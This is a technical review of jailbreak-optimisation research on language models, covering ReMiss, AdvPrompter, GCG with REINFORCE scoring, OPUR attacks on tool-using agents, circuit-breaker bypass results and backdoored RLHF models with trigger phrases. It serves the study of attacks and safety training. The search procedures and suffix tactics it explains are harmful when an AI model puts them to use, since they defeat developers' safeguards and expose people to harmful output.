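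The comparison used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen successful prompt as better than a randomly chosen failed one. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The reward gap had an AUROC of 0.97 and target loss had 0.82, so the gap misordered about 3 pairs in 100 and target loss about 18. Prompts with a reward gap below zero almost always worked.

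Here, "worked" means that the response contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "Sorry". The gap includes the probability of y+, which will usually contain one of those phrases. The test therefore largely measures whether a score that includes the probability of refusing can predict the absence of a refusal. Target loss doesn't include that probability. If a suffix makes the model ramble about something else, y+ becomes unlikely, which lowers the gap unless the reference model changes in the same way. The response also contains no refusal phrase, so the test counts a success where a human reader would count a failure.

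Other researchers have noticed the weakness of such labels. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), which uses a list of 30 phrases as its main judge, warns that the list may miss creative or implicit refusals. *Snare* (2026) avoids phrase lists because they offer only indirect evidence of success. Xie and colleagues also used two language-model judges to compare the attacks' overall success, and ReMiss still outperformed the others, but the AUROC figures depend on the phrase list.

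The test also doesn't compare the implicit reward with the target's log-odds alone, so it can't show whether the reference model matters. Those log-odds already take the refusal's probability into account. If they also reached 0.97, the improvement over target loss would come from adding y+, not from the implicit reward.

The way the prompts were chosen also complicates this result. Each search had already selected prompts that did well on its own score, so that score is less useful for telling its successes from its failures. Because ReMiss lowers the gap and succeeds more often, a low gap is partly a sign that ReMiss produced the prompt. Differences between the searches can't explain the whole result, though. In single attempts on this model, ReMiss succeeded 48.1% of the time and AdvPrompter 19.5%. If each search supplied half the prompts and succeeded at those rates, predicting success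 only from which search produced each prompt would give an AUROC of 0.66.

Finally, the AUROC compares prompts written for different requests, while a search compares suffixes for the same request. Some requests are easier to jailbreak than others, so a score could get a high AUROC mainly by separating easy requests from hard ones. The published AUROC therefore doesn't show whether, for a single request, the suffix with the smaller gap is more likely to work.

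### Expected harmfulness

Expected harmfulness uses neither fixed response. If h(y) accurately estimates the probability that y is harmful, the sum of π(y | x′) × h(y) over all responses y equals the probability that the attack succeeds. Target likelihood is the logarithm of this sum when h is 1 for a single string and 0 for all others.

It matters that the judge rates the response. *Adversarial Reframing* (Sakib, Kar and Das, 2026) rates the prompt instead. Its search rewords a request until a safety classifier rates it as safer, while a second measure keeps the wording close enough to the original. In the main example, the safety score rises from 0.05 for the original request to 0.80 for the fifth rewording. But the fifth rewording asks about the harm in order to guard against it, so a good answer might not be harmful.

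Nobody can add up the ratings of every possible response, so Geisler and colleagues estimate the effect of a change in the prompt from a few samples. They use REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning. In its basic form, their score for K sampled responses is

the sum over i of [h(yᵢ) − the average rating of the other samples] × log π(yᵢ | x′).

Suppose three responses have ratings of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Their weights are 0.75, −0.30 and −0.45, so the search favours changes to the prompt that make the first response more likely and the other two less likely. With just two samples, a harmful one rated 1 and a refusal rated 0, the weights are 1 and −1, and the score becomes log π(y−) − log π(y+). The log-odds are thus the two-sample case of this score, with both samples fixed at the start. REINFORCE keeps replacing the samples, so if the model switches to a new way of refusing,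 the search can start avoiding that refusal too.

In practice, the method uses up to four responses: an agreeing opening that the attacker supplies, a random sample, the model's most likely response, and the best harmful response found so far. When every rating is zero, the weights would be zero too, so the method uses a small constant to move the search away from the current harmless responses.

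The team put this score into GCG and left the rest of the attack unchanged. GCG uses gradients, which most attackers on closed models don't have, so the score is more relevant here than GCG itself. On 200 HarmBench requests, the attack's success rate rose from 35% to 73% on Llama 3 8B, from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B, and from 86% to 95% on Vicuna 7B. The team also attacked a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a form of training meant to disrupt the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. The paper's headline result for that version is a rise from 2% to 50%.

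That headline combines several changes. With the same agreeing opening, the new score raised success from 2% to 23%. The 50% comes from supplying harmful responses that had already worked on the unprotected model, and only on the requests for which such responses existed. A comparison using AdvPrefix separates the effect of the score from that of the opening:

| Opening supplied | Score | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
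|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Target likelihood | 35% | 2% |
| AdvPrefix | Target likelihood | 70% | 14% |
| Standard | REINFORCE | 73% | 23% |
| AdvPrefix | REINFORCE | 81% | 48% |

On ordinary Llama 3, a better opening helped nearly as much as a better score, so much of the apparent flaw in target likelihood came from a badly chosen target. Against circuit breakers, neither change was enough alone, but the two together did far better. The experiment didn't test the log-odds or the reward gap, so it doesn't show whether a judge improves on a fixed refusal or whether a reference model would add anything.

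In a smaller experiment, Geisler and colleagues removed the need for gradients by replacing GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random token swaps, and kept the REINFORCE score for choosing among them. This beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. The attacker still needs token probabilities to compute log π(yᵢ | x′), and each step takes between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds, depending on how long and how harmful the responses are, compared with 1.3 seconds for ordinary GCG.

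A score built on a judge also inherits the judge's mistakes. The GCG experiments used the same HarmBench judge to guide the search and to count successes. Parallel experiments with another gradient method used a different judge to guide the search. On Gemma 1.1 2B, that search's success rate was 96% according to the guiding judge but 70% according to the HarmBench judge, on responses of the same length. When the search followed target likelihood, the two rates were closer, at 66% and 58%. Some of the apparent improvement was therefore specific to the guiding judge. Most of the advantage remained, though. On full-length responses, the success rate according to the HarmBench judge was 82% with the new score and 56% with target likelihood.

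### Few harmful responses at the start

In practice, expected harmfulness works worst as a score early in a search, when almost every response is a refusal and a few samples are unlikely to include a harmful one.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood*, clarify what is missing. Write J(x′) for the expected harmfulness of a prompt, and define a new distribution over responses,

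q(y) = π(y | x′) × h(y) / J(x′).

This gives most weight to responses that are both harmful and likely. They prove that

gradient of log J(x′) = the average, over responses drawn from q, of the gradient of log π(y | x′).

The proof uses the fact that the gradient of π(y | x′) equals π(y | x′) times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of J is therefore the sum of π × h × (gradient of log π), and dividing by J turns the weights π × h into q.

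If the targets come from q, a small step that raises expected harmfulness also raises the likelihood of the targets. Suppose the model refuses 98.9% of the time, gives a vague answer rated 0.2 in 1% of cases, and gives full instructions rated 1 in 0.1% of cases. Expected harmfulness is then 0.003. Because q weights each answer by its probability times its rating, the vague answer gets a weight of two thirds and the full instructions one third. The best targets at this point include the vague answer because it is ten times as likely as the full instructions. The targets change as the prompt changes, whereas GCG's fixed opening is a single guess at q that the attacker keeps throughout the search.

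The identity also explains the lack of early signal. Even when J is tiny, the search has a useful direction to move in, because dividing by J removes the effect of its size. But the attacker lacks samples from q, and drawing them requires finding harmful responses, which is the original problem. Until the attacker finds some, the search has to use substitutes. Geisler and colleagues' results fit this account. Adding a random sample to the agreeing opening left the success rate on Llama 3 at about 35%. Adding the best harmful response found so far raised it to 56%, and adding the model's most likely response as well raised it to 73%.

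Similar algebra works without gradients. For a new prompt x″, the ratio J(x″)/J(x′) equals the average of π(y | x″)/π(y | x′) over responses drawn from q, as long as the ratings don't depend on the prompt. An attacker who has a few harmful responses and can read token probabilities could therefore rank new suffixes by how much more likely they make those responses. With few samples, the estimate will be rough and will miss a suffix that elicits an entirely different harmful answer.

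The choice of judge affects how scarce the signal is. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges rated the same 12 million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One rated 4.4% of them unsafe and the other 0.3%. At those average rates, a search that draws four responses per prompt would get at least one unsafe rating about 16% of the time with the first judge and 1% of the time with the second. The first judge gives the search more unsafe ratings to follow, but some of them may be wrong.

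Xu and colleagues used their identity to build OPUR, an attack on agents that call software tools. It samples several runs of the agent, inserts the name of the tool the attacker wants called at plausible points, and uses the edited runs as targets for a gradient-based search. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, OPUR succeeded 75% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 51% for REINFORCE and 38% for GCG. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection, OPUR succeeded 49% of the time and REINFORCE 47%. OPUR chooses its targets by how easily the tool name fits into a run and doesn't rate their harmfulness, so they are only a loose substitute for samples from q. An earlier attack, UDora, which also edits the agent's own runs, had already reached 62% on AgentHarm.

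## ReMiss, a beam search for prompts with a low reward gap

Xie and colleagues built the ReMiss attack on the reward gap. Most of its method comes from an earlier attack, AdvPrompter, which scores prompts by target likelihood. Comparing the two is therefore a fair first test of whether a search does better with the reward gap, although they also differ in other ways.

### Training a model to write suffixes

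GCG runs a new search for every request. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a second language model, the generator, to read a harmful request and write a suffix for it. Once trained, the generator takes a second or two per request, while GCG took about 20 minutes in the paper's tests. Training the generator for a target with seven billion parameters took about 16 hours on two A100 graphics processors, roughly as long as GCG would need for fifty requests.

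The generator starts as the pretrained Llama-2-7b, and there is no existing set of good suffixes to train it on. Gradients can't flow back from the target's response to the generator, because the suffix between them consists of discrete tokens. The team also tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with poor results. They settled on alternating between searching for suffixes that score better than those the generator writes on its own and training the generator on the results with supervised fine-tuning. The training examples come from a store of up to 256 past suffixes, which favours those that worked and scored well.

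The search gets its candidate tokens from the generator, so each step improves the other. Early in training, the search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN, an older attack that uses gradients to look for readable suffixes. Later it matched or beat AutoDAN while testing 48 candidates for each new token instead of about 2,000.

AdvPrompter's score is based on the target likelihood, but it weights the log-probability of the first token of y− by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on, because the opening of a response strongly influences the rest. It also penalizes suffixes to which a pretrained model assigns low probability. This fluency penalty steers the search towards text that might pass a simple filter, which can catch GCG's gibberish suffixes.

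### The score and the loop

Xie and colleagues kept the alternation between search and training and replaced the target likelihood with a weighted reward gap. For a request x and a suffix s, with x′ standing for x followed by s, ReMiss minimises

L(s) = w × log[π(y+ | x′) / π(y− | x′)] − log[π_ref(y+ | x′) / π_ref(y− | x′)] − λ × log π_ref(s | x).

With w at 1, the first two terms are the reward gap. The last term is the fluency penalty, and λ sets its strength. The search for one request runs as follows:

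1. Sample a refusal, y+, from the target's response to the unmodified request, and take the harmful completion, y−, from the dataset.
2. Sample 48 possible first tokens from the reference model, score each one, and keep four.
3. Extend each of the four partial suffixes with 48 next tokens sampled from the reference model, which gives 192 candidates.
4. Compute L for every candidate and draw four at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(−L/τ), where τ is 0.6.
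5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the suffixes are about 30 tokens long, then pass a low-scoring one on for training the generator.

ReMiss uses a stochastic beam search, which randomly samples the suffixes it keeps, favouring those with low L. A search that extended only the best suffix would discard any token whose benefit appears a few tokens later. Paulus and colleagues found that keeping several suffixes gave much better results than keeping one.

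Each search scores about 5,800 partial suffixes, far fewer than the 256,000 complete ones that GCG evaluates in its original setting. But training repeats the search ten times for each of 312 requests, so it scores about 18 million candidates, each requiring the target's log-probabilities for both y+ and y−. Training took about 21 hours on two H100 processors for the seven-billion-parameter targets and 31 hours for the thirteen-billion one. After training, the generator writes suffixes from the request alone, so the attacker no longer needs the target's probabilities or a y− for each new request. The published success rates count attempts made with the finished generator, so they leave out nearly all of the attack's use of the target.

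ReMiss's published algorithm takes its candidate tokens from the reference model, whereas AdvPrompter takes them from the generator. The reference model never changes, so ReMiss's candidates don't get better as the generator learns.

### One step of the search

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the search is keeping two partial suffixes, AB and AC, where each letter is a token. The reference model proposes D and E as continuations of AB, and F and G as continuations of AC. The fluency penalty is −log π_ref(s | x), w is 50, and λ is 1.

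| Candidate | Target's log-odds of refusing | Reference model's log-odds | Reward gap | Fluency cost | L | Chance of being drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABD | 4.00 | −3.0 | 7.00 | 9.0 | 212.0 | 14% |
| ABE | 3.98 | −2.0 | 5.98 | 10.5 | 211.5 | 32% |
| ACF | 3.97 | −3.5 | 7.47 | 9.2 | 211.2 | 53% |
| ACG | 4.20 | +1.0 | 3.20 | 8.0 | 217.0 | 0.003% |

For ACF, L is 50 × 3.97 + 3.5 + 9.2 = 211.2. The search will probably keep ACF and ABE and almost certainly drop ACG, which has by far the smallest reward gap and is the most fluent of the four.

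With w at 1, the four values of L would be 16.0, 16.5, 16.7 and 11.2, and the search would almost certainly keep ACG. That would be a mistake, since the target's odds of refusing with ACG, 67 to 1, are the worst of the four for an attacker. ACG has a small gap because its last token made the reference model favour refusing. A large w helps the search avoid suffixes that shrink the gap this way instead of making the target less likely to refuse, which is probably why Xie and colleagues found that a larger weight worked better in practice.

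The large weight also makes the draw less random, so chance matters only between candidates with nearly equal L. With the formula as printed, a difference of 0.05 in the target's log-odds changes L by 2.5, which makes the better candidate 64 times as likely to be kept.

### Results

Xie and colleagues tested ReMiss on AdvBench, which pairs 520 harmful requests with agreeing responses. They used AdvPrompter's split of 312 requests for training, 104 for validation and 104 for testing. ASR@1 is the share of test requests for which a single suffix works, and ASR@10 is the share for which at least one of ten works. An attack counts as a success if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals.

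| Target | ReMiss, ASR@10 (ASR@1) | AdvPrompter | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13b | 94.2% (48.1%) | 67.5% (19.5%) | 78.4% (23.1%) | 81.2% (29.4%) |
| Vicuna-7b | 98.1% (49.0%) | 87.5% (33.4%) | 84.9% (63.2%) | 82.7% (36.7%) |
| Mistral-7b | 100% (88.5%) | 96.1% (54.3%) | 86.5% (51.9%) | 99.0% (46.2%) |
| Llama 2 7b | 10.6% (4.8%) | 7.7% (1.0%) | 2.1% (1.0%) | 2.1% (1.0%) |

Against Llama 3.1, ReMiss had an ASR@10 of 40.4% and AdvPrompter had 27.9%. Both attacks did much better on Llama 3.1 than on Llama 2, even though Llama 3.1 is newer. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and the four models in the table in 2023, so these rates don't show how well ReMiss would work against a current model.

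ReMiss has the highest ASR@10 on every target in the table. On Vicuna-13b, it succeeds on 98 of 104 requests, against about 70 for AdvPrompter. On Mistral-7b, every method works, so ASR@10 barely distinguishes them, but ReMiss leads by 34 points on ASR@1.

The exception is ASR@1 on Vicuna-7b, where AutoDAN succeeds on 63.2% of requests and ReMiss on 49.0%. AutoDAN had the advantage of gradients, but the AutoDAN and GCG figures in the table come from universal suffixes, in which one suffix has to serve for every request. Universal suffixes are the natural comparison for a generator facing requests it has never seen, but they aren't the strongest form of either attack. When GCG ran a separate search for each training request, Paulus and colleagues measured an ASR@1 of 95.4% on Vicuna-13b and 23.7% on Llama 2, compared with 73.1% and 13.1% for ReMiss on its own training requests. An attacker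 with access to gradients, only a few requests and time to search on each one would have done better with GCG.

ReMiss succeeds less often on test requests than on training requests. Its ASR@1 falls from 73.1% to 48.1% on Vicuna-13b and from 77.6% to 49.0% on Vicuna-7b. The generator evidently learned some things that only apply to particular requests. Allowing ten attempts makes up for most of the drop on the Vicuna models but helps much less on Llama 2, where ASR@1 is 4.8%. If each suffix had an independent 4.8% chance of working on every request, ten suffixes would succeed on 39% of requests. The actual figure is 10.6%, so the successes cluster on a few requests and extra attempts on the others mostly fail.

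The main comparison takes AdvPrompter's results from its own paper, where they are averages over three training runs, while ReMiss's results come from one run. Xie and colleagues also reran AdvPrompter and got lower figures, with an ASR@10 of 74.0% instead of 87.5% on Vicuna-7b and 3.8% instead of 7.7% on Llama 2. To their credit, they put the higher published figures in the main table. The discrepancy gives an idea of how much results can vary when a different team trains the same attack. Such variation could explain the 3-point difference between ReMiss and AdvPrompter on Llama 2, but the 27-point difference on Vicuna-13b is probably too large.

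ReMiss beats AdvPrompter on the Vicuna models, but it is harder to say whether the reward gap is the reason. ReMiss added the refusal y+ and the reference model's odds to the score, dropped the extra weight on early tokens, and took its candidate tokens from a different model. Any of these changes could have helped, and the Vicuna results can't separate their effects.

### Fluency

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the suffix ACF in the example, with a total of 9.2 over three tokens, has a perplexity of about 21. On Vicuna-13b, the average perplexity was 18.8 for ReMiss's suffixes and 15.9 for AdvPrompter's, compared with 79.1 for AutoDAN's and more than 100,000 for GCG's. On Mistral-7b, ReMiss's attacks were less fluent than both AdvPrompter's and AutoDAN's, with a perplexity of 70.6 compared with 41.6 and 57.4.

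An attack should succeed more often if its prompts can be less fluent. To account for this, Xie and colleagues varied λ from 1 to 10 in searches against Vicuna-7b and plotted ASR@1 against perplexity. ReMiss succeeded more often than AdvPrompter at the same perplexity, so its lead on that model doesn't come from less fluent prompts.

Many of the suffixes for Vicuna-7b read like something a person might write. Some ask for the answer in another language, some present the request as the continuation of an earlier document, and some turn it into a fill-in-the-blanks exercise. The search found these tactics without being given examples. The suffixes printed in the paper for Llama 2 are strings of headings, stray nouns and scraps of markup, but their average perplexity is only 47.4. Llama-2-7b, the reference model used to measure this perplexity, also proposed the tokens and supplied the fluency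 penalty. The search therefore finds text that is likely under that model, which includes a lot of web-page debris because the model was trained on web pages. The low perplexity shows that the text is ordinary by Llama-2-7b's standards, but not that it is "human-readable", as the paper calls it.

### Transfer to GPT models

Few closed models provide access to the probabilities that ReMiss needs for its search, so Xie and colleagues took the generator they had trained against Vicuna-7b and tried its suffixes on two OpenAI models from 2023. On GPT-3.5-turbo, ReMiss had an ASR@1 of 85.6%, compared with 40.4% for AdvPrompter, and an ASR@10 of 100%, compared with 91.3%. On GPT-4, ReMiss had an ASR@1 of 22.1%, more than three times AdvPrompter's 6.7%. Its ASR@10 there was 48.1%, compared with 41.3% for AdvPrompter, a difference of only seven requests.

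Oddly, suffixes from a generator trained to lower Vicuna-7b's odds of refusing worked on 49.0% of requests against Vicuna-7b itself, but on 85.6% against GPT-3.5-turbo, which the search never used. Perhaps GPT-3.5-turbo was more vulnerable to fluent text of this kind. Its success rate would then reflect that vulnerability more than how well the search exploited Vicuna's safety training. Differences in how the two models phrase refusals could also affect the success rates, which were counted using a list of phrases.

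Xie and colleagues report that the attacks also transfer to requests from HarmBench. This is a harder test of the generator than AdvBench's own test set, because AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so some of its test requests closely resemble ones the generator trained on.

### Eleven requests on Llama 2

Llama 2 was the most resistant target, and Xie and colleagues ran their ablations on it, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time. Those ablations are the only direct evidence on whether the reference model matters to the search, and they rest on ReMiss's 11 successes, only three more than AdvPrompter had. Even if the training run were typical, a sample of this size would be compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 18%. On the training requests, AdvPrompter had the higher success rate, 17.6% to ReMiss's 14.7%.

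The quality of the 11 is also doubtful. The paper prints six responses from Llama 2 as cases where ReMiss succeeded and AdvPrompter failed. Three answer nearly identical requests about insider trading and mostly define the offence. A fourth was supposed to be a video tutorial on committing fraud, but the suffix changed the subject and the model wrote about the health benefits of golf. A fifth is the outline of a story about a car theft. Only the sixth, about insurance fraud, plainly lists methods. When LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the responses, ReMiss's ASR@10 on Llama 2 fell to 7.7% and AdvPrompter's to 3.8%.

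ReMiss was more successful than AdvPrompter when Llama 2 had more protection. This protection was an older system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Llama 2's developers withdrew because it made the model refuse so often. With this prompt in place, ReMiss had an ASR@10 of 5.8%, or six requests, and AdvPrompter succeeded on none.

But ReMiss was not the strongest attack on Llama 2 at the time. Paulus and colleagues had also tried a "warm start", in which they ran their search against Vicuna-13b and fine-tuned the generator on the suffixes it found before the usual training against Llama 2. This raised AdvPrompter's ASR@10 from 7.7% to 46.1%, more than four times ReMiss's figure, although the suffixes were less fluent, with a perplexity of 158.8. ReMiss's comparison table omits this version. The warm start did not change the score guiding the search, so a better starting point for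 the generator raised the success rate on Llama 2 by far more than the whole difference between AdvPrompter and ReMiss. *ProAdvPrompter* (Di, 2025) reports a two-stage successor that reached 99.68% on Llama 2 in ten attempts. ReMiss's low rate was therefore due to the attack and its training, since other suffixes succeeded against the model much more often.

### What the ablations can bear

All 11 successes disappeared when Xie and colleagues removed the reference model. This is the hardest result to explain, because the reference model's log-odds had only one seventy-fifth of the weight of the target's. The paper went through five versions between June 2024 and April 2025, and an earlier one gives the weights as 100 and 150 instead of 50 and 75, which would make the reference model's share even smaller.

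A term that small could matter as a tie-breaker. At each step the search compares 192 candidates that mostly share the same text and differ in their last token, so many will leave the target's log-odds nearly unchanged. If two candidates differ by 0.02 in the target's log-odds, that contributes 1.5 to the difference in L, which a difference of 2 in the reference model's log-odds would outweigh. Thirty such choices in a row might be enough to keep the search from overdoing its attack on y+, as Xie and colleagues suggest. This mechanism is a guess, and the ablation doesn't test it.

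The other possible explanation is luck in training. The 104 requests aren't independent trials, because one generator writes the suffixes for all of them. Whether a training run finds a kind of suffix that works on Llama 2 therefore determines whether several attacks succeed or none do. If the trials were independent and had the same underlying success rate, a split of 11 to none would occur less than once in a thousand times. The warm start shows how much can depend on what the generator learns early. Because each setting was run only once, we can't tell from the experiment whether the score is useless or the generator was unlucky.

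Replacing the reference model is harder to interpret than removing it. With TinyLlama-1.1b in its place, ASR@10 didn't change and ASR@1 fell to zero, a drop of only five requests. If only one suffix in ten worked on each of the 11 vulnerable requests, a single attempt per request would succeed on about one of them, so zero would be unsurprising. The unchanged ASR@10 is also hard to interpret, because the reference model in ReMiss supplies half of the reward gap but also proposes the tokens, measures fluency and serves as the generator's starting point. If TinyLlama filled all of these roles, as the published algorithm implies, the experiment shows that the system as a whole can work with a smaller reference model from other developers, but not that TinyLlama's probabilities are a good substitute for Llama 2's in the score.

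These experiments would have been better run on Vicuna-13b, where ReMiss succeeds on 98 of 104 requests, so a partial loss would be visible. It would be enough to compare target likelihood, the target's log-odds, and the log-odds with the reference term, using the same token proposals and several training runs for each. If adding y+ to the score produced most of the improvement over AdvPrompter, little of the improvement would be due to the reference model.

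## Whether jailbreaks are cases of reward misspecification

ReMiss could work well even if the theory behind it were wrong, because a search only needs a score that tends to improve as prompts get closer to working. Xie and colleagues claim more than this. They say that reward misspecification during training is the primary cause of jailbreaks. By their definition, a reward is misspecified at a prompt if it ranks the harmful completion above the refusal when people would rank the refusal higher. Their argument needs four premises:

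1. Every safety-trained model is optimal for some reward.
2. At jailbroken prompts, this reward ranks the harmful completion level with the refusal or above it.
3. The model complies because of this ranking.
4. The ranking is wrong because the reward learned in training fails on unfamiliar prompts, or because developers taught it from noisy preferences.

### A reward for every model

Every model is optimal for some reward, including a safety-trained one, so no experiment could count against this premise. This is a problem only because the argument uses "reward" to mean both the training reward, which is whatever the developers used to score responses, and the implicit reward, which an outsider calculates afterwards from the probabilities two models assign to responses.

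The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) applies the term "misspecification" to the training reward. Developers can't train directly on what they want, so they train on a stand-in built from human labels, AI labels or automatic checks. The stand-in is misspecified when it doesn't rank responses in the order the developers would. Xie and colleagues blame jailbreaks on the training reward, but they measure the implicit reward.

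The implicit reward and the training reward agree only if training reached its optimum. Suppose a reward model gives the refusal 10 points and the harmful completion none at some odd prompt. With β at 1, the optimal model's implicit reward would also be 10 points higher for the refusal than for the harmful completion. If training never used a prompt like this one, the finished model might have a gap of zero. Its implicit reward would then be misspecified at that prompt, even though the training reward was right.

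A developer would want to know whether the training reward was wrong or training didn't go far enough, because more training should help only in the second case. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the damage from an imperfect training reward grows exponentially as developers weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Optimising a wrong reward harder therefore makes matters worse.

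Xie and colleagues argue that outsiders can measure only the implicit reward. Developers train in several phases and rarely disclose the reward they used, while the implicit reward captures the combined effect of every phase. This is a good reason to calculate it, but a low reward gap describes the finished model, and showing what went wrong in training requires further evidence.

### Reward gaps at jailbroken prompts

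The most controlled evidence that the implicit reward misranks responses comes from the five backdoored models, which other researchers had made from Llama2-7b by running RLHF on tampered preference data. Each model has its own trigger phrase. Xie and colleagues sampled y+ without the trigger and y− with it, then measured how often the gap was below zero:

| Text added to the prompt | Prompts with a gap below zero |
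|---|---|
| None | about 20% |
| Triggers belonging to the other models | about 40% |
| The model's own trigger | about 99% |

The 99% is much less impressive because of how the responses were sampled. By construction, the model tends to write y− when the trigger is present and y+ when it is absent. Adding the trigger therefore makes y− likely and y+ unlikely under the target model, while the reference model has never learned what the trigger means.

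There is a general reason to expect this result. The average implicit reward of a model's own responses to a prompt is the KL divergence between the model and its reference at that prompt, which is never negative. On average, then, a model's responses score well on its own implicit reward, whether or not they are harmful. A negative gap in the last row mostly confirms that the trigger changes what the model writes.

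The 40% is harder to interpret. A trigger made for one model should be just an odd string to another. Xie and colleagues take the first two rows as a sign that the models are reasonably aligned, but by their definition the reward is misspecified at 40% of these prompts. Either odd strings weaken these models' refusals, or a threshold of zero produces many false positives. Counting the harmful responses in that condition would show which explanation is right.

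One strength of the experiment is that the origin of the models' fault was known. The tampered data had trained them to favour complying when the trigger was present, and the gap reflected this. The gap can therefore detect a ranking that training got wrong. The experiment does not show whether ordinary jailbreaks, which nobody planted, have the same origin.

For ordinary jailbreaks, y− came from AdvBench rather than from the attacked model, which removes most of the circularity. The gaps on unmodified requests were positive and close together for every target. With ReMiss's suffixes added, the gaps dropped to around zero and nearly half were negative, except on Llama 2. All its gaps stayed positive, although ReMiss got an answer without a refusal phrase on 4.8% of test requests in a single attempt. Mistral-7b may also have been jailbroken despite positive gaps. The attack succeeded on 88.5%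 of requests, so if only about half of Mistral's gaps were negative, it succeeded on more than a third of requests even though the reward was still higher for refusing.

Defenders can point out that the Llama 2 successes were few and mostly poor, and that Xie and colleagues also count a gap "close to" zero as misspecified. But the paper gives no threshold for "close to", so any small positive gap at a successful jailbreak can count as support.

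Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, provide independent evidence about requests that nobody has modified. For the first token of a response, they compared the model's score for its favourite refusal token with its score for its favourite agreeing token. The difference equals the log-odds between the two tokens. They measured it on all 520 AdvBench requests, in three small models before and after safety training:

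| Model | Median log-odds of refusing before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | +14.8 |

Training raised the log-odds of refusal on 97.5% to 99.8% of requests, depending on the model. This increase is in effect a reward gap for one-token responses, so the implicit reward almost always ranks refusal higher before an attack. Measuring the first token is also reasonable because the most likely first token was a refusal token on 92.1% to 98.8% of requests.

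### From a wrong ranking to a harmful answer

A model's log-odds of refusing are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap, so the sign of the gap alone doesn't determine what the model writes. Using Li and Liu's medians, if a suffix brought the finished Qwen model to even odds between refusing and agreeing without affecting the base model, the reward gap would still be +3.8 in favor of refusing. If a suffix instead brought the Gemma model's gap down to zero, the odds would still be about 11 to 1 in favor of the refusal token, as in the base model. Real suffixes would shift the base models too, but a wrong reward ranking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a jailbreak.

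A model's implicit reward can even rank responses correctly when the model never produces a correct one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* describes an experiment that trained Pythia-1B on a puzzle about graphs. The preferred responses were routes that visit every point once and return to the start, and the rejected responses were routes that don't. On unseen graphs, the model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, but the model didn't produce a single correct route. The paper proves that a reward can favour correct responses by a margin of δ while making them at most exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. If their probability starts at one in a billion and the factor is 100, it rises to at most one in ten million.

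The best reply is to grant the logic but point out that, at a gap of zero, the model chooses as its base version would, and most base models comply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests and the base version of Gemma-7B to 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the chat versions. In models like these, refusals come almost entirely from safety training, so removing the reward's preference for refusing comes close to removing the refusal. That would explain why a gap below zero was such a good sign of success on Vicuna-13b, but not why some jailbreaks work when the gap is positive.

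One could also define misspecification more strictly, so that a reward is misspecified whenever it favours refusal too weakly to outweigh the reference model's tendency to comply. Every jailbreak then counts as misspecification, but only because the definition restates that the model complied.

In *LIAR*, Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) assume that the model is optimal for a proper safety reward, rather than a faulty one, and ask how far an attacker can still push it. Their measure, the "safety net", is the difference in score on a harmful reward between a model optimal for that reward and the model that results from training the safe model further towards it. A large difference means that the safe model resists. They prove an upper bound on this difference and treat a higher bound as a sign of better protection, but the true difference could be zero however high the bound is.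 In the simplest case they mention, the harmful reward is the safety reward with its sign reversed. If the safety reward runs from 0 to 1, their bound is 2, although the difference can never exceed 1. The framing makes sense, but the theorem doesn't show that any particular model is protected.

### Noisy preferences

As evidence that training rewards are faulty, Xie and colleagues cite reward models that rank fewer than 80% of pairs correctly when the two responses differ subtly, but the difference between a refusal and instructions for a crime isn't subtle. Noisy preferences also can't explain ReMiss's clearest results, which are on Vicuna, because Vicuna's developers fine-tuned it on shared conversations that no rater had ranked. Some of those conversations may have been bad examples, but that would be a different fault from noisy preferences.

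Clean preferences don't guarantee a sound implicit reward either. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, tried to make two chat models refuse more often. They sampled two responses to each harmful prompt, had a judge label them, and ran DPO with refusals always preferred to other responses. The training loss fell as expected, but the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

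The two responses in most pairs were too alike. The models already refused most of these prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a separate reward model chose between them. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses in a pair can lose probability to other responses while the difference between them widens. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer "No" rather than "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became much more likely.

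Each token can be treated as a vector, and tokens with similar meanings point in similar directions. Training raises the probability of tokens whose vectors align with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels the negative meaning they share, and what remains can point towards "Yes". Razin and colleagues restored the refusals by training only on the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations, according to the measure they used.

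These models fit half of Xie and colleagues' account. When we pool the prompts and treat all refusals as one response and all other answers as another, the log-odds of refusing for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fall from +1.1 to −0.7, which makes the reward gap −1.8. The implicit reward therefore favours compliance, as their theory predicts for a model that complies. But the preferences ranked compliance above refusal only where the judge made a mistake, and the prompts were as familiar as they could be, so the fault arose in the optimisation.

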